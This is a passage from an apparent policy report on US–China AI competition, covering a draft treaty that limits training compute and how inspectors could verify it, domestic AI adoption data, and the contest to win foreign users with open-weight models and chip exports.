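If China's leaders share the journal's concern, an agreement may be easier to reach, because they would value American restraint for its own sake. The bargain would look more like the assurance game. But leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible may also decide that China has to reach it first. The article therefore makes a safety deal seem more plausible, but it also slightly weakens the assessment that China is not pursuing AGI.

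Many Chinese officials are more worried about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. An American negotiator who talked only about runaway superintelligence might miss the risks China is most ready to act on.

### What inspectors could check

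The most detailed public design for a limit that binds both countries is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, presented in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

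The draft sorts the training of new models by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², developers can do as they like.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft allows.

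Inspectors can enforce these limits because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that come from a few suppliers. Governments would first find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. They would track new chips from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data center.

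A rough calculation shows why the draft sets the chip limit so low. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A developer with one unmonitored group of chips therefore could not reach the upper threshold quickly, but a developer that secretly linked many groups might.

Inspectors would also have to work out whether monitored chips were training a new model or running an old one. At first they would need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later do some of this work, reducing the need for inspections and allowing more uses of AI.

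The draft also bans some AI research, because a new algorithm that produced the same ability with a tenth of the computing power would let a developer make a much more capable model without crossing the computing threshold. The ban draws on the experience of governments that restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons. But an algorithm needs no special factory, and a small team can test many ideas on a few chips, so inspectors would probably catch a large secret training project more easily than a small secret research group.

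A stricter limit can be easier to verify than a milder one. Enforcing a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes requires detailed access to a company's software and records, because inspectors have to follow how its staff use each new model. Under a ban on large-scale training, they mainly have to find out whether any is happening. The United States can impose a waiting period on its own companies fairly easily, but two governments that distrust each other might find a stricter rule more practical.

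Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The treaty would end the American lead, give up some benefits of AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They believe the treaty would work if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

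### Which agreements depend on the assessment

An agreement to report incidents does not depend on China's goals. If an AI agent attacked foreign computers by mistake, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick explanation would help, especially if the two countries were racing and already suspected each other. The channel announced in September is therefore worth having even if China is pursuing AGI.

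A dialogue with Beijing on AI risk is harder to maintain than to create. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on an agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

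Cooperation against terrorists and criminals doesn't require trust in China's intentions. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both countries. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua says its basis is one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest."

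Misuse could still become a difficult subject, because China's most capable models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards. China would give up little by exchanging information about terrorists, but it could lose many of the foreign users it hopes to win if it agreed not to release the weights of models that are good at hacking. If the assessment is right, Beijing might find a rule about release harder to accept than a distant limit on superintelligence.

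China should agree to a high limit on training more readily if it is not pursuing AGI. It would have more trouble accepting the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, which is so low that Chinese companies could not train the kind of models they already sell. A higher limit would restrict the United States more than China. If it were above what Chinese laboratories could reach with their present chips, it would restrict only American companies for now, and Congress would be unlikely to accept it.

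The other question is whether China would comply. Without inspections, an American government would have to rely on the assessment that China is not pursuing AGI being true now and staying true, even though states have secretly broken treaties before. Good inspections would largely remove the need to rely on it. They would have to be very good if either government believed the winner of a race could dominate the world, and could be less intrusive if neither did.

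US chip restrictions could help or hinder an agreement. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, which analysts saw as a test of the countries' fragile truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for inspections. But that would give Chinese companies more computing power before anyone knew whether the inspections worked, so a careful offer would release chips in stages and only to monitored data centers.

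## Should adoption at home take priority over the frontier?

The United States has to decide how much effort to put into using the AI it already has. Rinehart (2025) argued in *China's AI Strategy* that American attention to AGI research and regulation may get in the way of more immediate gains from AI. Froman similarly worries about the "wrong finish line". Both would shift American attention towards adoption, meaning the spread of AI into ordinary use by firms, households and government. The case for this shift is good, and it does not depend on China being ahead in adoption, which nobody has shown.

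### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the main theory behind this advice in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals did, more than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. General-purpose technologies are those, like electricity, that have uses in almost every industry.

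A general-purpose technology does little by itself. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one long shaft. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some fuel, but the large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. That took money, engineers who understood both electricity and the trade in question, and managers willing to reorganise. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. A lead of a year or two matters little over a period that long. Ding puts more weight on the schools, professional societies and technical standards that give a country a large supply of competent engineers.

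One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. German firms dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the time, and Europe led in much basic research. But American firms were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to make them interchangeable. The methods spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers standardized screw sizes, which made it easier for one industry to borrow from another.

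A few industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful minerals. Ding himself told a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book is about how technology drove Britain's earlier rise, if it did, and is not an overarching explanation of that rise.

Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, according to an interview in The Wire China. He does not conclude that China is winning.

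### China's AI Plus programme

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its plan for AI Plus in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation, and it has three target dates:

- By 2027, more than 70% penetration of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents.
- By 2030, more than 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
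- By 2035, a full transition to an intelligent economy and society.

The State Council's targets count devices and agents, and it did not specify what the percentages are out of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, wearables and home appliances, so China could make a good deal of progress towards 90% just because people replace their old phones. Americans often mistake these percentages for shares of the economy. Froman describes them as shares of key sectors, and VandeHei's goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy may also derive from them.

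Ministries have since added plans for particular industries. The manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A plan for the software industry followed in October 2026. It would put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, ChinaTechNews reported in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

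Official figures on AI adoption in China are hard to reconcile. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported the state planning agency's figure that AI had penetrated more than 80% of "key industries". Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. "Larger" here means above the official threshold for industrial firms, which is annual revenue of 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Both figures could be right if the planning agency counts an industry as penetrated when only some of its companies use AI. The ministry's figure is more informative because it counts companies. It is also well below an earlier ministry estimate, cited by Froman, that over 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form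 of AI by the end of 2025, though that estimate may refer to bigger firms.

China has opened more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can try AI applications before paying for them in full. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, said many applications had until recently been sample projects. He warned schools, hospitals and public bodies against putting concepts ahead of practical results.

Public money can speed up robot production. *The AI Race Goes Global*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, describes how the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $30 million) in the robot maker UBTECH. The company's plant there reportedly built its 1,000th Walker S2 humanoid robot six months after its first. Chen and Rithmire also note that AI use remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, that overinvestment has strained public finances, and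 that automation may worsen youth unemployment.

### Which country uses AI more?

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compared three surveys and concluded that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones said they used generative AI, but a slightly larger share of the American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 put use at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft found that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese people.

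Newer data have widened the gap between the estimates. In September 2026, China's official internet research centre, CNNIC, reported more than 700 million users of generative AI and an adoption rate above 50%, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). CSIS calculates that Microsoft's estimate of 15.4% implies only about 150 million users. The two counts are roughly a year apart, so both can be right only if use rose almost fivefold in that time.

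Much of the gap probably comes from how Microsoft counts users. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts from anonymous records of activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for devices its records don't cover. People who use AI only on a phone are therefore counted only through an adjustment. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software. CNNIC relies on what users report, and its total counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with AI all day.

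Estimates of American adoption vary just as much. The Census Bureau found that 24.6% of all businesses with employees used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That claim is too broad, because the data cover only businesses whose spending passes through Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly, but 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

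Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about use in any business function in November 2025, measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

| Origin of the figure | Who is counted | What counts as use | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
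| Microsoft, November 2025 report | People aged 15 to 64 | Using a generative AI product, estimated mainly from Windows devices | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| CNNIC, June 2026 | Chinese people | Using generative AI, as reported by users | – | Over 50% |
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | Businesses of all sizes with employees | Any business use in the past two weeks | 24.6% | – |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% | – |
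| Industry ministry, December 2026 | Manufacturers above about $3 million in revenue | Adopting AI, not further defined | – | Over 30% |
| State planning agency, December 2026 | "Key industries" | Not defined | – | Over 80% |

The fairest comparison leaves out the smallest American companies, since the Chinese ministry leaves out small manufacturers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census results by firm size. AI use was 23.8% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 40.7% among those with 250 or more. China's figure of just over 30% falls between the two. The comparison is rough, because the American firms come from every industry and the Chinese ones only from manufacturing, but it shows no sign of a large lead on either side.

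China has a clear lead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States. But it also has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is much smaller. And a robot that repeats a fixed movement may use no AI. The United States leads in cloud computing, which is how most firms get access to AI. CSIS adds that some American adoption relies on Chinese open-weight models, which makes it harder to treat the two countries' results as separate.

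### What an adoption policy would contain

The number of AI users is a poor measure of AI's economic effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives' own use of AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Ding's theory predicts roughly this pattern early on, when firms have bought the technology but not yet reorganised around it. The same pattern would also appear if the technology were less useful than its sellers claim.

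The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. Across an American economy of about $30 trillion, that increase would be worth about $240 billion a year. A government could justify spending several billion dollars to bring such gains forward, if the spending worked.

Smaller firms are the obvious place to start, because they use AI least. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network that already advises small manufacturers, received $175 million from Congress in fiscal 2024. Its advisers could help a machine shop choose a tool, connect it to existing equipment and work out whether it pays for itself. China's pilot bases have a similar purpose, but no published results show whether they are worth copying. The case for such help should not rest on job growth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) credits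 AI with job growth at small businesses, but growing firms may simply be more likely to buy new tools. In the Census data that Tabarrok cites, 95.7% of firms saw no change in employment from AI, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases.

Training would have to reach ordinary technicians, nurses and clerks, because Ding's history suggests that a broad supply of competent people matters more than a few brilliant researchers. Training is also the expensive part, since a $1,000 course for ten million workers would cost $10 billion. It would therefore make sense to run small trials of a few courses first and compare the workers who took them with similar workers who did not.

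Government can also act as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1 in August 2025, so price was not holding agencies back at the time. An agency still has to approve the software's security, clean up its records and change how its staff work. If it publishes what it learns, state and city governments can use those lessons instead of relearning them.

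Shared data and standards would help buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools needs a common test on patients like its own, and few hospitals could build one alone. China's market regulator issued three national guidelines in October 2026, including specifications for data sets and maturity benchmarks. The closest American project is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to data and computing. Its users are mostly scientists, so firms would benefit only indirectly. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

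Better measurement would cost little. The government could keep the Census question stable and ask firms how much time or money AI saved them, as well as whether they used it. But Washington should be wary of setting a national target like China's. Officials who have to reach 90% adoption have a reason to loosen the definition of adoption, and subsidies can produce excess capacity. CSIS reports that total profits in China's heavily supported electric vehicle industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024.

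### Whether adoption and the frontier compete

Adoption and frontier development compete for money less than participants in the debate suggest. Private companies pay for most frontier development, spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The adoption measures above would cost the government a few billion dollars a year, so cancelling one would not pay for the other.

Chips and electricity are different, because a chip that is training a new model cannot answer customers' questions at the same time. But running AI for a whole economy also takes a lot of compute, so a country that put adoption first would still need many of the data centers it is building now. It would use more of them to serve customers, and caps on research compute would have the same effect.

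Better models also bring in new users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links a surge in AI use in South Korea to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and reports a similar pattern in Japan. Use grew even faster in programming. After AI companies released stronger coding models, the number of code changes that AI agents contributed on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

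The United States builds most of the best AI models, yet it ranked 21st in the world for AI adoption in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using it, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1%. Model quality also cannot explain why large American firms use AI so much more than small ones, since both can buy the same models.

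Wider adoption and progress at the frontier support each other. Suppose the total benefit of AI is the share of firms that use it multiplied by the average gain to each user. At 25% adoption, a model that is 10% more useful adds 2.5% of what the whole economy would gain if every firm used today's models. At 50% adoption, the same improvement adds 5%, so wider use makes each advance at the frontier more valuable. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of wider adoption, since firms that have not yet adopted AI probably have less to gain than early adopters.

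The more serious doubt about putting adoption first is that AI may spread faster than electricity did. Earlier technologies spread slowly in large part because people had to adapt them to each trade. AI agents can increasingly do some of that work themselves, for instance by writing the software that connects a new tool to a company's old records. If they become good at it, a shortage of skilled people will be less of an obstacle, and a short lead at the frontier will matter more. The growth in AI-written code supports this view, but the 1.5 hours a week of AI use that Yotzov and colleagues reported is evidence against it. They published that figure early in 2026, so it may already be out of date. For now, adoption is the better use of an extra public dollar, because private investors already pay for the frontier and have little reason to train other companies' workers.

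### What still holds if China is racing

Most of the case for adoption at home would still hold if China were racing to AGI. A small manufacturer gains as much from a useful AI tool whatever Beijing intends, and revenue from new customers helps pay for frontier research. Tests, standards and skilled staff would also help the armed forces use new models sooner. China has not chosen between adoption and frontier research, since the State Council's plan also backs research on models, AI chips and very large computing clusters.

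Moving chips from research to serving customers would be harder to defend, and so would slowing frontier development to give firms time to catch up. Both would reduce the American lead in model capability, though a smaller lead is less risky if China is not pursuing AGI.

Americans also should not replace a race to AGI with a race to adopt AI. Whether a hospital should use an AI system depends on whether it helps patients, not on how many Chinese hospitals use one. A government that rewarded adoption for its own sake would raise the risk of the gradual handover of power that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

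## Should winning users abroad become a main aim?

Besides spreading AI at home, China's leaders want other countries to build on Chinese models. If the assessment is right, they care more about winning foreign users than about reaching AGI first, and the United States could neglect those users while concentrating on the frontier. Foreign users are worth competing for, but they can switch models easily, so supplying a popular model brings smaller gains than officials in Washington and Beijing suggest. Selling the computing and services around a model brings longer-lasting gains.

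### What a country gains from foreign users

The most obvious gain is revenue. A hospital in Kenya that sends questions to a model on an American company's computers pays for every answer. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the company that made the model earns nothing from it. Chinese companies accept this because free models attract developers who may later pay for integration and support, as Brookings explains.

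Supporters of exports also expect them to bring influence over standards. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards for building and using AI will spread along with American products. Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* adds that switching becomes more expensive over time, and that the assumptions behind a system's first design tend to outlast the contract. Such lock-in is plausible for a complete system. A ministry that keeps its records in one company's cloud, and has written its security rules around it, would find moving slow and expensive. A model alone is much easier to replace, often with a few changed lines of code and a round of tests.

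American developers have already lost users this way. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. A year later, none of them was among its ten most used open models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). American developers have also lost ground in South Korea. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a Korean study of the models that local developers published on Hugging Face. In 2023, 79.5% of these were built on American models and 1.2% on Chinese ones. In the first eight months of 2026, the shares were 35.9% and 49.3%. Chinese developers could lose users just as quickly.

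Data and security ties to a supplier depend partly on where the model runs. A hosted service passes the user's documents through the supplier's computers, where the supplier, and perhaps its government, can read them. Users who download the model and run it themselves avoid this, but the model keeps whatever its developer trained into it, such as an official line on Taiwan or a hidden flaw.

The last gain is leverage, because a supplier can cut off a hosted model overnight. If users have downloaded the model, the supplier can only withhold the next version. The old copy keeps working, though it loses value as better models appear, and running it takes chips. The largest Chinese open model released by July 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in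 memory would take ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. A country without such chips has to rent them.

| Gain | From a hosted model | From a downloaded model | From cloud services and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Payment for each use | None, except for support | Rent, or sales and later replacements |
| Standards | Weak, since users can switch | Weak, since users can switch | Stronger, since moving is expensive |
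| Access to data | Yes | No | Depends on who runs the data center |
| Leverage | Immediate cut-off | Withholding later versions | Cutting off rented computing, or withholding new chips |

### Where the contest stands

Chinese models lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese ones 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. China had taken the lead only in the summer of 2025. Of the new models that developers made by adapting an existing one, 70% were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

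These download counts are a poor measure of how much the models are used. An automated test may download the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once may serve millions of customers. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. None of these figures covers the closed models that American companies sell access to.

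Evidence of use also favours China, at least among developers who watch their costs. In July 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and a Claude model came seventh, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Airbnb's chief executive has said its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Other American companies may be using Chinese models less openly. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in their papers, but that US patents hardly ever do. They suspect the reason is legal and political caution.

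Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Z.ai lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The saving on a finished job is proportionally smaller. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Closed models keep a large advantage in science. On one test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most open models scored below 10%.

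China's cloud companies may matter more in the long run than its free models. Brookings reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI services in emerging markets. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages, marketed as combining Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models for buyers with little technical expertise. A government that buys one would find it harder to switch suppliers than a developer who has downloaded a free model such as Qwen. But China is short of advanced chips, and each one Huawei sends abroad is one fewer for Chinese developers.

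### Xi Jinping's offer

Xi made the case for Chinese AI on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). He promised training and AI cooperation centres for countries in BRICS, ASEAN, Latin America and the African Union.

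China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation the day before, with 29 member countries. Thirty-five countries had backed the United States' AI Opportunity Statement, and only Kazakhstan had joined both. Signing is easy for a government, so the two lists are a poor guide to what their members will buy.

The speech fits the assessment, because Xi presented AI as a technology to spread and compared it to the steam engine and electricity. But a government could also give away today's models while working towards AGI, so the speech does not prove the assessment. The offer may also have limits, since Reuters had reported earlier that month that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models.

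### The American AI Exports Program

The main US effort to win users abroad began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI packages, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. A full stack includes chips and servers, data systems, models, security software and cloud services. Commerce launched the programme in October 2025 and took its first proposals from April to June 2026.

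Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program, three times as many as officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work. In November, Commerce chose 33 consortia and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the government's new term for AI. American diplomats will now offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Packages that buyers choose get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

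By early December the programme had therefore mostly produced a list of approved sellers rather than sales. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection gives a consortium government support but no export contract. A large chip deal followed a week later, but Commerce did not credit it to the programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centers that American companies operate.

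Even future sales may be hard to interpret. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so another contract would not show that the programme had helped. A better measure would be sales to buyers who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier or bought nothing.

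The first round also required every consortium to offer all the layers, although many buyers already have a cloud provider and want only a model or an application. A second route, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply with only the layers a particular deal needs.

### Amazon's Ergo and other American open models

Packages of closed models do not help a buyer who wants to keep a copy of the model. American companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, released several open-weight models in autumn 2026. On 1 December, Amazon released another, Ergo, which it built for programming and for agents that do office work.

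Amazon (2026) published these scores, in which higher is better:

| Test | Ergo (US, open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | GLM-5.3 (China, open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (US, closed) | GPT-6 Astra (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
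| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi wins eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it keeps their data out of training. But they consist of Amazon's own work, which may favor a model that Amazon designed. Ergo is clearly competitive with the best Chinese open models, though it may not be better.

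On the private software test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which implies about $14 per task for Opus. Anyone can run and modify Ergo without a licence fee, but a company with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement before it can sell Ergo as a service, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon gives away the model and protects its hosting business, much as Chinese cloud companies do.

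### One ministry's choice

Suppose a finance ministry needs 10,000 software repairs a year, similar to the tasks in Amazon's private test. Automated checks catch every failed repair, and a programmer spends two hours fixing each one. Each fix costs $20 in a country where programmers earn $10 an hour and $200 where they earn $100.

| Choice | Cost of AI | Failures left to fix | Total at $20 per fix | Total at $200 per fix |
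|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $16,000 | 4,140 | $99,000 | $844,000 |
| Ergo | $14,000 | 3,460 | $83,000 | $706,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $141,000 | 1,470 | $170,000 | $435,000 |
| Ergo first, then Opus for its failures | $63,000 | 1,470 | $92,000 | $357,000 |

The last row rests on the cautious assumption that Opus could have solved every task that Ergo solves. Between the two models alone, Opus is the better buy once a fix costs more than about $64. A ministry in a poor country would therefore choose the cheap open model, and one in a rich country would choose the closed model or a combination. This helps explain why open models appeal so much to developing countries. Many companies already send simple tasks to cheap models and hard tasks to expensive ones, so a supplier can lose most of a customer's requests and still keep the most valuable.

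The result depends heavily on the test. Opus scores slightly below Ergo on DeepSWE, so judging by that test, the ministry would have no reason to pay more for Opus. The ministry should try the models on its own repairs before choosing.

The ministry also has to consider whether the supplier might cut it off. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models and restored it 18 days later, according to Lawfare. At $200 per fix, using Opus alone saves the ministry $271,000 a year compared with Ergo. If an 18-day interruption cost it $50,000 a day, or $900,000 in all, a yearly chance of interruption above 30% would cancel the saving. Keeping a downloaded copy of Ergo as a backup would greatly reduce the loss.

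### Risks of selling widely

Selling AI to more people gives more people access to dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A company can screen and monitor the users of a hosted model, but not the users of one whose weights it has released. Releasing an open model may add little danger if equally capable ones are already available, as may be true of Ergo in science, where Kimi scores higher. But that would not justify releasing the weights of a frontier model that is better at hacking than anything people can already download. American companies can sell such models as a hosted service and release the weights of weaker ones.

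Chips sold abroad may also reach China, physically or through rented access. Commerce announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in the same week that it named its consortia, because it saw a higher risk of diversion in those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting rules. The exemption and the Qatar deal suggest a compromise between promoting exports and restricting them, in which most of the chips go to data centers that American companies run. This lowers the risk of diversion and keeps more of the revenue and leverage in American hands, but it gives the host country less of the independence it may want.

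Foreign customers also use computing power that American companies could use for research or for customers at home. Their payments help fund more computing power, but new data centers take time to build. A cap on research compute would leave more for customers. China has much less compute, so releasing models with open weights suits it well, because users supply the chips to run them.

Buyers' distrust is the hardest problem, because the United States created much of it. Xi made his offer a month after the interruption to Anthropic's models, and any government deciding whether to run its tax system on American AI would have noticed both. Restrictions may also strengthen the Chinese alternative. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers' activity on open language-model projects rose much more than Americans' did around major US policy changes, though the policies may not have caused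 the rise.

Washington could promise existing customers a notice period before any cut-off, except in emergencies it has defined in advance. It could also encourage sellers to include an open-weight backup in their packages. These steps would give up some leverage, but that leverage is of little use if it frightens buyers away. Chinese suppliers would have a similar weakness if Beijing restricted access to China's best models, though copies already downloaded would keep working.

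### How much priority it deserves

If China is not pursuing AGI, winning users abroad should be a main aim of American AI policy. It is a useful aim even if China is pursuing AGI, because sales help pay for research. The government can help most with trade staff, financing and predictable rules, which cost little compared with frontier development. Chan also suggests grants and subsidised computing for American open models. These subsidies make most sense for reaching buyers who need their own copy of a model, because companies already have good reason to pursue customers who will pay for a hosted service.

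Developers can switch models easily, which is a reason not to hurry. If American companies spend three extra months testing a model, they may lose some developers, but a better or cheaper model can win them back, as Qwen won developers from Llama. Delay matters most for cloud and data center contracts, which last much longer, but winning those depends more on price, financing and trust than on having a model that is a few months ahead.

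## Do chip export controls depend on China racing to AGI?

American export controls on chips would keep most of their justification if China were not pursuing AGI. The Commerce Department has defended them mainly on military grounds, and a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy still needs many chips. But one important reason for the controls, preserving the US lead in developing AGI, would weaken. The controls also make it harder to judge whether China is pursuing AGI, because a shortage of chips may be part of why it does not appear to be racing.

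### From the first controls to the November 2026 rule

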